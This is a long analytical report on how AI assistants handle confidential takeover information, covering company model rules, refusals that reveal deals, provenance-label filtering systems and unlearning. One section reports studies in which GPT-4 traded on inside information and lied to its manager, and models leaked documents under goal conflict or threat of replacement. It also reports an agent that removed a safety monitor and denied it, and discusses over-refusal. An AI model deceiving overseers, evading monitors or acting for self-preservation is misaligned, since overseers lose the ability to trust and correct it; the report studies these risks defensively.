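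Small errors in these judgments add up. Suppose an assistant refuses only if all four point toward refusal, and it gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. For a real secret, it reaches the right decision in

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of cases and lets nearly one secret in five through. A designer could make it refuse whenever any one of the four raises an alarm. It would then catch almost every secret, but it would also refuse nearly one in five questions that raise no concern on any of the four counts.

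### Refusing ordinary research

Investment research is full of words that could trigger a refusal, even when a question involves no confidential information. Directors of American companies must report most trades in their own companies' shares to the SEC, usually within two business days, and many investors follow these reports. So someone who asks whether insiders at Calder have been buying is asking about public filings. Hedge funds openly speculate about which companies will receive takeover bids, and a student may want to know how they do it.

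AI models have refused harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 such questions, including how to kill a Python process (Python is a programming language). Llama 2, a Meta model from that year, refused more than a third of them outright when it ran with its standard instructions. Current models are much better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but XSTest contained no company secrets, so it is weak evidence of how an assistant would behave with a real one in its files.

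The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who types only "legal insider trading". The model should explain that company insiders may trade their own shares if they follow the regulator's rules. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model apologizes and declines to discuss insider trading at all. The model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous.

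### OpenAI's rules

The 2025 Spec judges unlawful requests mainly by what the user reveals about his intentions. The model should refuse to help someone who indicates that he wants to do something illicit, even if it would have given him the same information in another context. If his purpose is unclear, the model should normally help, and it should never ask him about his purpose to decide. So it should refuse a trader who writes that he wants to buy Calder before the announcement, but the rule would not apply to the lawyer's partner, who asks an innocent question. This approach is narrower than that of O'Keefe and colleagues, whose law-following agents would have to consider whether the help itself was lawful.

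A rule on confidentiality is more useful in the Calder leaks than a rule on intentions. The February 2025 edition of the Spec barred the model from sharing "privileged" information with unauthorized people or using it for others' material benefit, and gave trading on confidential information as an example. By default, the rule covered OpenAI's own unpublished instructions, the model's hidden reasoning and whatever a developer had explicitly labeled confidential, so an unlabeled draft in a shared folder would not have been covered automatically.

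A warning inside the draft does not bind the model either. Under the 2025 version, text in retrieved documents has no authority, and the model should treat any instruction there as information. This protects users from web pages with hidden commands, but it also means that "do not show this to the trading desk" at the top of the Calder draft is only evidence of what the bank wants. The bank should put the prohibition in its own instructions to the assistant, which outrank the trader's. The lawyer can have her document checked or summarized, because the model should assume that users have permission to provide what they paste in.

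OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. One of the five values in the new version is care, which includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A banker's habit of not discussing clients' deals is one such norm.

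The revision also has a new section on context, meaning information a model has from memory, earlier conversations, files and tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, quotes the rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available." The model should weigh the benefit of using context against risks such as revealing it to the wrong audience. The section also requires "contextual integrity". For example, if a woman once told the model she was pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this.

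That example closely matches the email variant, in which the lawyer's agent writes to an outsider. It is less useful in the household variant because the assistant thinks it is answering the lawyer privately, and OpenAI expects personal context to be appropriate in private answers. In the bank variant, the trader is the user and the secret belongs to someone else.

Another of the new rules can conflict with confidentiality. KIberblick reports that the model should give full and correct answers to questions about how it used context. If the trader asks whether the assistant consulted any deal files on Calder, such an answer would confirm that these files exist. OpenAI could reasonably give confidentiality priority here, but a model that had learned only the rule on openness would reveal the deal by answering honestly about its sources.

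Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions almost unchanged. OpenAI's explanation of the highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and violations of applicable laws. A takeover price is not personal information, so the first concern does not cover it. The second applies only if disclosing the price is illegal, and the law on who may disclose it is unsettled. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example supports this criticism, since hardly anyone would defend telling the colleagues. Reasonable people could disagree about what an assistant should tell a trader who asks for an honest opinion of Calder.

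*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow them. A bank cannot rely on the Spec to predict what its assistant will do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, make clear that the company's rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties, so a lawyer who leaks a client's price could not defend herself by saying that OpenAI allowed the upload.

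### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules. The company wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule Anthropic might have written. The document's short list of things Claude must never do concerns disasters such as weapons of mass destruction and attacks on power grids, and does not include leaking a takeover price.

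Claude is instead supposed to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes handling entrusted information responsibly. It may decline to repeat material from its context that seems sensitive, as long as it doesn't lie about it. This discretion suits a case like the Heron papers, in which no single document is obviously secret and a list of forbidden topics would miss the danger. But a bank has to show regulators that it has reasonable policies and enforces them, and a fixed rule is easier to test than a model's discretion.

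The constitution also limits what a deployer can make Claude hide. Even if the deployer restricts a topic, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, though not necessarily why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This is sensible for someone with a medical question, but a trader who asks about Calder and hears "I can't help with that company" may infer that there is nonpublic information about it.

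### Models that recognized the secret and used it

A model may judge correctly what is confidential and still fail to act on that judgment. The GPT-4 trading experiment that Manabat and the Skadden lawyers cite is an example. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, described it in 2023 in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. The pressure came from a manager's message that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, the model's failed search for safe trades, and a colleague's prediction of a downturn. An employee then told the model about an unannounced merger and warned that management would not approve of trading on the news.

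GPT-4 bought the shares in about three quarters of the runs. In roughly 90% of those cases it then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. Firmly telling the model not to trade on inside information reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

Apollo showed a version of the experiment at the British government's AI summit that November. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) reports that the model at first declined to trade because the risk was too great. After more pressure, it reasoned that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk." So the model had correctly judged that the information was secret and that it should not use it, and better definitions of MNPI would not have helped.

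Manabat pairs this study with Anthropic's experiment on a fictional company's email, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one scenario, a model could send confidential documents to a competitor and had a reason to do so, such as a goal that conflicted with the company's new strategy or a plan to replace the model. All 16 models, from several developers, leaked the documents in at least some runs. The leaking almost stopped when the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement. Explicit instructions not to share confidential information reduced the leaking but fell far short of preventing it. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behavior in real use.

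The competitor experiment concerns a different failure from the Calder leaks. If the lawyer's assistant makes a mistake, it will probably include the price because doing so seems helpful, as models often did in the leak benchmarks. The assistant has no conflict with her client and is not trying to help anyone trade. The two simulations are more relevant to agents that have both confidential files and a strong performance target, such as one that has to win business for the bank's trading desk.

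We can't infer from either result how often a model from late 2026 would do the same. CI-Work, PiSAs and AgentCIScope cover newer models, but they measure whether a model passes information to the wrong person while doing a task. They do not test the model under pressure to profit from information it recognizes as secret. Concealment, at least, still occurs. Constantin notes that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

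Repeating the trading simulation today would also be difficult because recent models often notice that a scenario is staged. A model that refuses to act on the merger tip may be behaving well or may have recognized a famous test. OpenAI's revised rules address part of this problem. According to Mowshowitz's quotation, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. A convincing new test would need realistic files, an ordinary request and no obvious temptation.

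### How a refusal gives the deal away

Suppose an assistant recognizes every secret and never discloses one. It can still tip off the bank's trader by refusing at the wrong moment.

Imagine that 2% of listed companies have a live deal and that the bank's assistant holds the papers for all of them. It always refuses to discuss a company when it holds deal papers, and it refuses 1% of the time otherwise, perhaps because it misreads the question. Out of 1,000 companies, 20 have deals and produce 20 refusals. The other 980 produce about 10. Of roughly 30 refusals, 20 therefore point to a deal:

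0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 67%.

Before the trader asked, a guess that Calder had a deal had a 2% chance of being right. A polite refusal raised that chance to 67%. If he rephrases the question and the assistant refuses again, the chance rises above 99%, provided that its mistaken refusals occur independently. If the assistant answers instead, he learns that the bank has no deal papers on that company.

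The refusal is worth money. If knowing about a live deal were always worth $5.60 a share, as in Calder's case, the refusal would be worth about

0.65 × $5.60 = $3.64 a share,

or 10% of the market price. That overstates its value in practice, because the papers might show that Calder is the one buying, or only that it wants a loan. But the trader can ask about hundreds of companies in an afternoon and look for refusals that fit the other evidence. He can also ask about the same company every morning. If the assistant discussed Calder freely on Monday and won't on Thursday, he has learned roughly when the deal began.

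If the trader bought Calder on this inference, he would probably be using his employer's confidential information just as O'Hagan did, although he could say nobody had told him anything. An outside client who drew the same inference would have no such duty under American law.

The U.S. Supreme Court noticed a similar problem in *Basic v Levinson*, the case about the company that denied merger talks. A company may normally say "no comment" without misleading anyone. In a footnote, the Court considered the suggestion that investors would take this as an admission, and said that may well be so if companies truthfully deny rumors when there are no talks and say "no comment" only when there are. If a company says "no comment" every time, whether or not there are talks, investors learn nothing from it.

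### Watch lists and restricted lists

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades by keeping two lists of companies. In a 1991 joint memorandum, the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (FINRA's predecessor) described both lists as parts of a firm's information barriers.

Staff can see the restricted list, and the bank limits or bans trading and recommendations in the companies on it. The watch list is confidential, and normally only compliance, legal and a few others can see it. The watch list does not stop anyone from trading, but compliance staff quietly review trades in the listed companies' shares and investigate anything suspicious. A bank will typically put Calder on the watch list when it starts work for the bidder and move it to the restricted list when the deal becomes public. If Calder appeared on the restricted list earlier, traders at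 the bank could guess why.

If an assistant refuses to answer questions about any company whose deal papers it holds, the watch list in effect becomes a restricted list, because anyone can find out which companies are on it by asking about them one at a time.

The bank could have the assistant work like the watch list instead. When the trader asks about Calder, the assistant answers as it would about any other company, and compliance gets an alert that he cannot see. If he places an unusually large order that afternoon, someone looks into it. The bank can tell its staff that it monitors their questions without saying which ones set off an alert.

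But monitoring cannot undo a disclosure. If the assistant has already revealed the $50 price, the alert only helps the bank catch the trader. Blocking his order would limit the damage, but it would also confirm his suspicion, and he could still tip off a friend. The lawyer's home also has no compliance department to receive an alert. A provider could monitor household accounts for conversations about possible deals, but few customers would welcome that.

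### The same refusal for every company

A refusal reveals nothing if the assistant gives it just as often when there is no deal. One way to arrange this is to add refusals at random. With the figures above, the trader's inference weakens as the assistant refuses more of the questions about companies without deals:

| Refusals when there is no deal | Chance of a deal after one refusal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
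| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

An assistant can disguise the refusals that are due to inside information by also refusing legitimate questions, but it has to refuse half of all legitimate questions before a refusal becomes nearly useless to a trader. If the refusals are random, the trader can get around them by repeating the question, unless the assistant always treats the same company the same way.

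Refusing a whole category of questions is better. The bank could forbid the assistant to predict takeovers or recommend purchases for any company, while letting it discuss published accounts. American intelligence agencies similarly refuse to confirm or deny that certain records exist, a reply known as a Glomar response. The assistant must decide whether to refuse based on the wording of the question, regardless of what the files contain. The bank must also keep the rule the same from week to week, even when an important client complains.

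How much harm a refusal does depends on who uses the assistant. The lawyer's partner loses little if a household chatbot never recommends individual shares. But a bank's research analysts ask about possible takeovers as part of their job, and if the assistant refused to answer, they would probably ask another chatbot that the bank cannot monitor.

### Answers from public sources only

The assistant could instead answer the trader from public sources alone. It would describe Calder's results, its debts and what analysts have published, and give the same view it would have given if the bidder had hired another bank. The trader would get his research without a refusal that could tip him off about the bid. Because he would remain unaware of the draft, the bank would also have a better chance of using its defense under Rule 10b5-1.

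This works reliably only if the model can't see the draft. A model that has read the draft and been told to ignore it may still write about Calder more enthusiastically, or with suspicious care. In the experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, harmless answers carried traces of a secret number, which suggests that an instruction to keep quiet can itself leave traces in a model's answers.

The assistant must not lie about what it has done either. If it told the trader that the bank had no information about a bid, it would repeat Basic's mistake. It can truthfully say that its answers on listed companies use only public sources, as long as it attaches the same notice to every such answer. The notice would also ease the conflict in OpenAI's rules, because the assistant could fully answer a question about its sources without confirming that deal files existed. It would satisfy Anthropic's requirement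 too, since every user would know what the assistant could not help with.

The deal team still needs an assistant that can read the draft, so the bank would have to run separate versions or separate sessions for the two groups. The method fails in the training variant because the price is in the model's weights, and limiting the assistant's searches to public websites doesn't remove it.

Some clients would also get worse advice than the bank could have given them. Suppose a client asks whether to sell Calder at $36. Using public sources, the assistant replies that the shares look fairly priced. The client sells and misses a gain of $13 a share when the companies announce the deal. He may feel cheated when he learns that the bank was working on the bid. But a human analyst on the public side of the bank's information barrier would have told him the same thing, and so would an assistant at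 any bank that wasn't working on the bid.

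## Tracking where information came from and who may see it

For the assistant to answer the bank's trader from public sources, something other than the model has to keep the Calder draft out of the model's input. An ordinary program can do this by checking a list of permitted readers. The program doesn't need to recognize a secret or judge whether it is material, and the trader can't change the program's decision by rewording his question.

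### Filtering before the model reads

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, describes a filter of this kind for personal assistants with a memory. Each remembered item carries its audience, the people who were in the conversation when the assistant recorded it. Before the model writes anything, the program works out who will see the result, and it admits an item only if

viewers ⊆ audience,

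meaning that every viewer belongs to the item's audience.

Suppose the bidder tells the lawyer privately that it would pay up to $54 a share for Calder, and later agrees to a timetable in a group chat that includes Calder's lawyers. When the lawyer's AI assistant drafts a message to the group, the filter lets it use the timetable but not the $54 figure, because Calder's lawyers were not in the private conversation. When it drafts a message to the bidder alone, it can use both. An assistant that tagged both facts only as the bidder's could not make this distinction.

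The filter would also stop the leak in the email variant. The outside investor was not part of any conversation about the draft, so the agent would write its reply without having read the draft. If the program can't identify the viewers, it admits only public information.

Liu tested the filter on 79 invented scenarios, some with planted memories or people trying to extract facts from conversations they had not joined. It admitted all 79 permitted facts and none of the 79 forbidden ones, and it used only public information in all 16 cases where it was unclear who would see the answer. Liu acknowledges that these perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that excludes outsiders will exclude them whenever the program applies it. The tests mainly show that the program applied the rule everywhere it should have, and they do not measure how useful the assistant remained.

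Setting a permanent audience for information when it is recorded would also cause problems in a bank. A colleague who joined the deal team on Thursday could not use Tuesday's notes, while one who left the team for the trading desk would keep access to them. Checking the current list of deal team members, which banks normally keep, would solve both problems.

The filter fails in the household variant because every request from the shared account appears to come from the lawyer. The couple would need separate logins, or the assistant would have to keep the lawyer's work notes in a workspace that opens only with her work password.

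Filtering can avoid refusals that reveal a deal. One of the search functions Liu describes returns the same "not found" result whether an item is forbidden or does not exist, so the result reveals nothing about the bank's files.

### Labels that follow the information

Filtering alone doesn't protect copies, such as a summary of the draft in an open folder. To protect those, the restriction on the original has to stay attached to any information taken from it.

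Computer scientists call this method information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning set out its mathematics in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every item carries a provenance label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Anything the agent makes from several items gets a label that combines all their restrictions, so only people allowed to read every source may read the result. Before the agent sends information, a program checks the recipients against the label.

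Suppose the deal team consists of the lawyer, a banker and an analyst, and the analyst asks for a summary of Calder's annual report and the draft agreement.

| Step | Permitted readers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the annual report | Everyone | No restriction |
| It reads the draft agreement | Lawyer, banker, analyst | The restriction now covers whatever it writes |
| It writes a summary of both | Everyone ∩ {lawyer, banker, analyst} = {lawyer, banker, analyst} | The summary inherits the draft's label |
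| The analyst asks it to send the summary to the banker | The banker is on the list | The program sends it |
| The trader asks for the summary | The trader is not on the list | The program withholds it |

The symbol ∩ means the people in both sets. The summary keeps its label even if it never mentions the price, because the program doesn't check which parts of the summary came from the draft. Nobody has a reliable way to trace that through a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, a system has to assume that an answer carries the labels of everything the model read.

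The label also has to last after the conversation ends. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets agents run commands on a computer and attaches the labels to files. If the analyst's agent saved the summary on Monday, another agent that opened it on Friday would inherit the restriction, even after a restart.

### Two gaps in the existing designs

The designers of these systems were mainly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Labels therefore also record whether information came from a trusted source. FIDES can keep untrusted text out of the main model's context and have a separate model, which can't take any actions, extract the necessary information. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a stricter system, Google DeepMind's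 CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program before it reads any outside text, so the text can't change the plan. While the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and who may read it.

A bank that installed such a system with its standard settings could still leak the Calder price to the trader, who is the user in the bank variant. FIDES checks actions such as sending an email, but the published design treats answers to the user as harmless. Costa and colleagues note that the system can check answers too, and a bank would have to set it to do so.

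The other gap is an exception for trusted instructions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent send data if the recipients may read it or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Kim and colleagues use the same rule. It makes sense against attackers, since a user who asks to email a confidential file presumably means to. But most of the Calder leaks involve no attacker. If the analyst asks for a market update to send to the trading desk, and the assistant includes the price because it seems helpful, the exception lets it through. Kim and colleagues say that removing the exception would catch such mistakes, but would also cause more interruptions and fewer completed tasks.

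### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers often measure how much such protections reduce the number of tasks an agent completes with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o. The model completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings without protection, and 50% when it ran in FIDES with the checks turned on. A simpler agent with the same kind of checks completed 42%.

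Published results for CaMeL differ. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without protection. *SecureClaw* (2026), by the developers of a competing system, reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attempted attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The developers had to adapt CaMeL to their own test, which may account for part of the difference.

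Later designs let agents do more on their own. Kolluri and colleagues told the agent which labels and rules applied, so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, their agent completed 59% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES.

Kim and colleagues provide the most recent figures, from GPT-6.2 Sol, a model released in November 2026. Their agents did 17 office tasks three times each, such as planning a week from a calendar and messages. An unrestricted agent completed 94% of the runs. An agent with labels completed 59%, or 88% if a person could approve the actions the program blocked. The agent with labels needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an unrestricted agent that asked about every action it could not prove safe.

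Most of the losses were in tasks that mixed confidential and untrusted material, where the agent completed 6 of 27 runs without approvals. It completed all 15 runs that used confidential material from trusted sources only, but the exception for trusted instructions covers those runs. A bank that closed this gap would probably lose more tasks than the headline figures show, but none of these studies measured how many more.

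Approval is also a weaker safeguard in a bank than in these tests, where the approver never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests. And if the trader were the approver, he could release the Calder price to himself. The assistant would have to send the request to the deal team or compliance without telling him.

Some of this technology is already available. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation describes FIDES as experimental.

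### Keeping deals apart

Labels matter most when an assistant works on several confidential matters at once. Suppose the analyst also advises a client that is thinking of selling a factory to Calder. She asks the assistant to add what it has learned from both deals to a shared knowledge base. In the new entry on Calder, the assistant writes that the company is likely to have a new owner by summer and may be short of cash for acquisitions. The factory team now knows about the takeover, although nobody gave them the draft.

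Michael and colleagues call this cross-deal contamination. It is worse than a single misfiled document because the damage continues after someone finds and deletes the draft. The entry may have shaped other summaries, and the people who read it can't forget it. The factory team may also unknowingly base its advice to its client on another client's secret.

With labels, the entry would have only one permitted reader, because the analyst is the only person on both teams:

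{lawyer, banker, analyst} ∩ {analyst, factory adviser} = {analyst}.

That protects both clients but makes the entry nearly useless as shared knowledge. The assistant also has to know which sources went into the entry. Liu found that one store in the tested system, a database of people and companies, kept summaries that mixed facts from several conversations without recording which conversation each fact came from. The system let only the assistant's owner see those summaries.

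Separate stores are a simpler solution. Michael and colleagues suggest dividing data by deal team, company, account or contractual restriction, encrypting restricted material separately, and requiring approval before a model can use it. The assistant on the Calder deal would then search only Calder's files and public sources. If a configuration error let the factory team's assistant query the Calder store, that assistant would still lack the decryption key. A shared store made assistants more useful in the PiSAs experiments, but a bank can limit such a store to material that belongs to no client, such as templates and published research.

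Even with separate stores, the analyst may read both sets of files, and a program can't determine whether an idea she types into the factory team's assistant came from the draft.

### What the bank has to write down

The labels can come from an inventory. Michael and colleagues recommend one that records, for each restricted set of data, its source, the limits on its use, the securities affected, the people and systems that may access it, and the date the firm received it. The entry for the Calder draft might record that it came from the bidder on March 3, that only the deal team and its assistant may read it, and that they may use it only to advise on the purchase. It should also list Calder's shares, the bidder's, and probably those of its competitor Marlow.

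Limits on use need their own field because a list of permitted readers doesn't record them. The analyst may read the draft but may not trade on it. If an assistant used the draft to recommend shares to the analyst, a check of the reader list alone would allow it. Some confidentiality agreements forbid any financial benefit from the information, and Michael and colleagues point out that data vendors' licenses and joint venture agreements can contain similar restrictions.

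Expiry dates are harder to automate. If the companies plan to announce the deal on June 1, the bank could set the label to expire that morning, but the announcement might be delayed, and an assistant that relied on the date would then reveal the price early. It would be safer to have a person lift the restriction after checking the announcement. Even then, only part of the draft becomes public. The announcement may disclose the $50 price but not the $54 that the bidder was willing to pay.

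Information can also become outdated without becoming public. Calder's sales forecast from two years ago may no longer be material to investors, but the bank may still owe the client confidentiality. Michael and colleagues suggest stricter approval and monitoring for recent information than for old. An old date is therefore a reason to have a person review the label rather than let a program remove it.

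### Logs of what the model read

A record of questions and answers shows that the trader asked about Calder and was told it looked cheap, but not whether the model had read the draft. To find that out, the bank needs a copy of everything in the model's input when it wrote the answer, including retrieved passages and memory notes.

Liu's system saves this exact input, along with each item's source, its audience and the reason for admitting it. If the SEC later asked about the trader's purchase, the bank could show that the model had received only three published articles and Calder's accounts. This would help the bank use the defense for firms whose trader was unaware of the secret. Reconstructing the input later would be less convincing because the search program might find different documents.

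A log showing that the draft was in the input proves only that the model could have used it. Michael and colleagues mention "explainable AI", techniques that try to show why a model gave an answer, but they don't treat it as a complete solution. The practical response for a bank is to treat every answer written with the draft in the input as if it contained the draft, as the labels already do.

The logs also contain confidential information, so the bank has to label and restrict them as strictly as the documents. A log of everything the deal team's assistant read would contain the whole draft, perhaps hundreds of times, and an engineer searching it for a software fault could find the price.

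### Teaching the model discretion instead

A model can be trained to be more discreet without labels showing where information came from or who may see it. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,350 scenarios in which an agent writes a message using private information, each with two possible messages. In 3,516 assessments, 599 people recruited online marked which messages leaked something, which left out something important, and which was better overall, and explained their reasons.

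The researchers then used the assessments to train other models. A judge model read what people had said about a scenario before scoring new messages for it, and training rewarded higher-scoring messages. Tamber and colleagues report strong gains for small, openly available models, on both their own tests and existing ones.

Training can handle distinctions that a label on a whole document can't. If the lawyer needs to send the closing date to a printer, a label on the draft blocks the date along with the price, but a well-trained model might send the date and leave out the price. Training can also help in a home where nobody has labeled anything.

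Two people judging whether the same message was a leak agreed in about 78% of cases, and a bank can't run an information barrier on a standard that gives different answers about one time in five. The model also can't use judgment to work out whether a trader joined the deal team yesterday, but a program can look that up. Training is useful as a second defense, for information that the labels have already let through.

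### Wrong labels and missing labels

Even a program that enforces labels perfectly will enforce wrong ones. If someone opens the deal team's folder to the whole firm for an afternoon, a system that copies its labels from folder permissions will mark the draft as readable by everyone. If the labels persist, the draft may stay marked that way after the folder is restricted again. The bank would have to correct the label on the draft and on everything the assistant made from it.

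Pasting text often removes its label. FIDES normally treats the user's own messages as public, so if the lawyer pastes the draft into the conversation, the system treats the $50 price as public too. A bank would do better to assume that unlabeled material is restricted. In a sample configuration from Kim and colleagues, only the user may read a file without a label.

### Labels that block everything

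Strict defaults have the opposite problem. Because an answer inherits every restriction on what the model read, its permitted readership shrinks as the assistant reads more. Suppose each file in the bank excludes a tenth of the staff, chosen at random. An answer based on ten files could go to

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the staff, and an answer based on 30 files to 4%. In practice the same people tend to be excluded from many files, so the readership would shrink more slowly, but an assistant that searches widely could still produce answers that hardly anyone may read.

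The programs also overestimate what the model used. In the system that Kim and colleagues built, opening a file attaches its label even if the agent reads none of it. Tracking smaller pieces would help, and Costa and colleagues label parts of an email separately, such as the subject and the body. A contract is harder to divide this way once it is in a model's input, because text from different sources becomes a single stream there, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains. Another remedy, which Costa and colleagues mention, is to work out which inputs influenced an answer and generate it again from those alone.

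*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the rule with a second model. Its system, FlowSeal, intercepts every outgoing message. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is unknown to the system, a separate model compares the message with the records and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. The agent can't skip or dispute this check.

FlowSeal completed 72% of harmless tasks, but none when the researchers replaced the second model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient. Using the second model makes the system depend partly on a model's judgment again, and up to 3.3% of protected information leaked across several tests that tried to extract it. FlowSeal was also too cautious when sharing was allowed. It shared information in only 33% of the tests where the owner would have agreed to release it, partly because the agent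 often failed to ask. Other defenses shared it in 61% to 87% of these tests.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let an agent ask for a secret's label to be removed for all uses. They argue that a person should approve each release because whether it is proper depends so much on the situation. For example, the lawyer may want to send the price to the bidder's lender on Monday without making it available for everything else she writes that week.

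### Secrets inferred from permitted facts

Labels would not have stopped the Heron leak. If the client was allowed to read all three documents, he was also allowed to read anything the assistant worked out by connecting them. The MemJoin tests show that even a small model sometimes makes such connections.

A bank can reduce this risk by labeling the link. For example, it could restrict every document that contains the word "Heron" to the deal team, even if the rest of the document is routine. A program can find the word easily, but the rule would miss an email that said "the bird project" instead. It would also restrict catering orders and room bookings, which people outside the team may need to see.

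An agent's actions can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues prove that their method can stop restricted text from flowing directly to the wrong reader, but not that it stops people from drawing conclusions from what the agent does. If the assistant alerts compliance only when it has read a deal file, anyone who can see the alert learns that a file exists. To prevent every such clue, the agent would have to be barred from almost any visible action after reading a secret. This is another reason to filter information before the model reads it, because if the trader's assistant never opens the draft, the draft can't affect what it says or does.

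### Information already in the weights

None of these methods helps once a provider has trained a model on the draft, because the labels stay with the stored document and don't carry over to the model. A strict system would have to give the whole model the draft's label, so that only the deal team could use it. That is feasible for a small model trained for one deal, but not for a public chatbot. For ordinary services, the provider has to apply the filter when it chooses the training data.

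Removing information from a trained model is called unlearning. The only certain method is to retrain the model without the document, which is extremely expensive for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting a document would require retraining only one model. This can reduce accuracy, and developers don't normally build large language models this way.

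Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted text. They can make a leak much less likely in response to ordinary questions, which would be worth doing if strangers were asking about Calder. But the information may remain in the model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with methods meant to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers stored each weight with less precision, a routine way to reduce the cost of running a model.

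Unlearning also requires the provider to know what to remove. The bidder would have to report that its price had leaked, and probably supply the text, before anyone could test whether the unlearning had worked. By then the stranger may already have bought his shares. If the provider has released the weights publicly, it can correct its own copy but not copies that others have downloaded.
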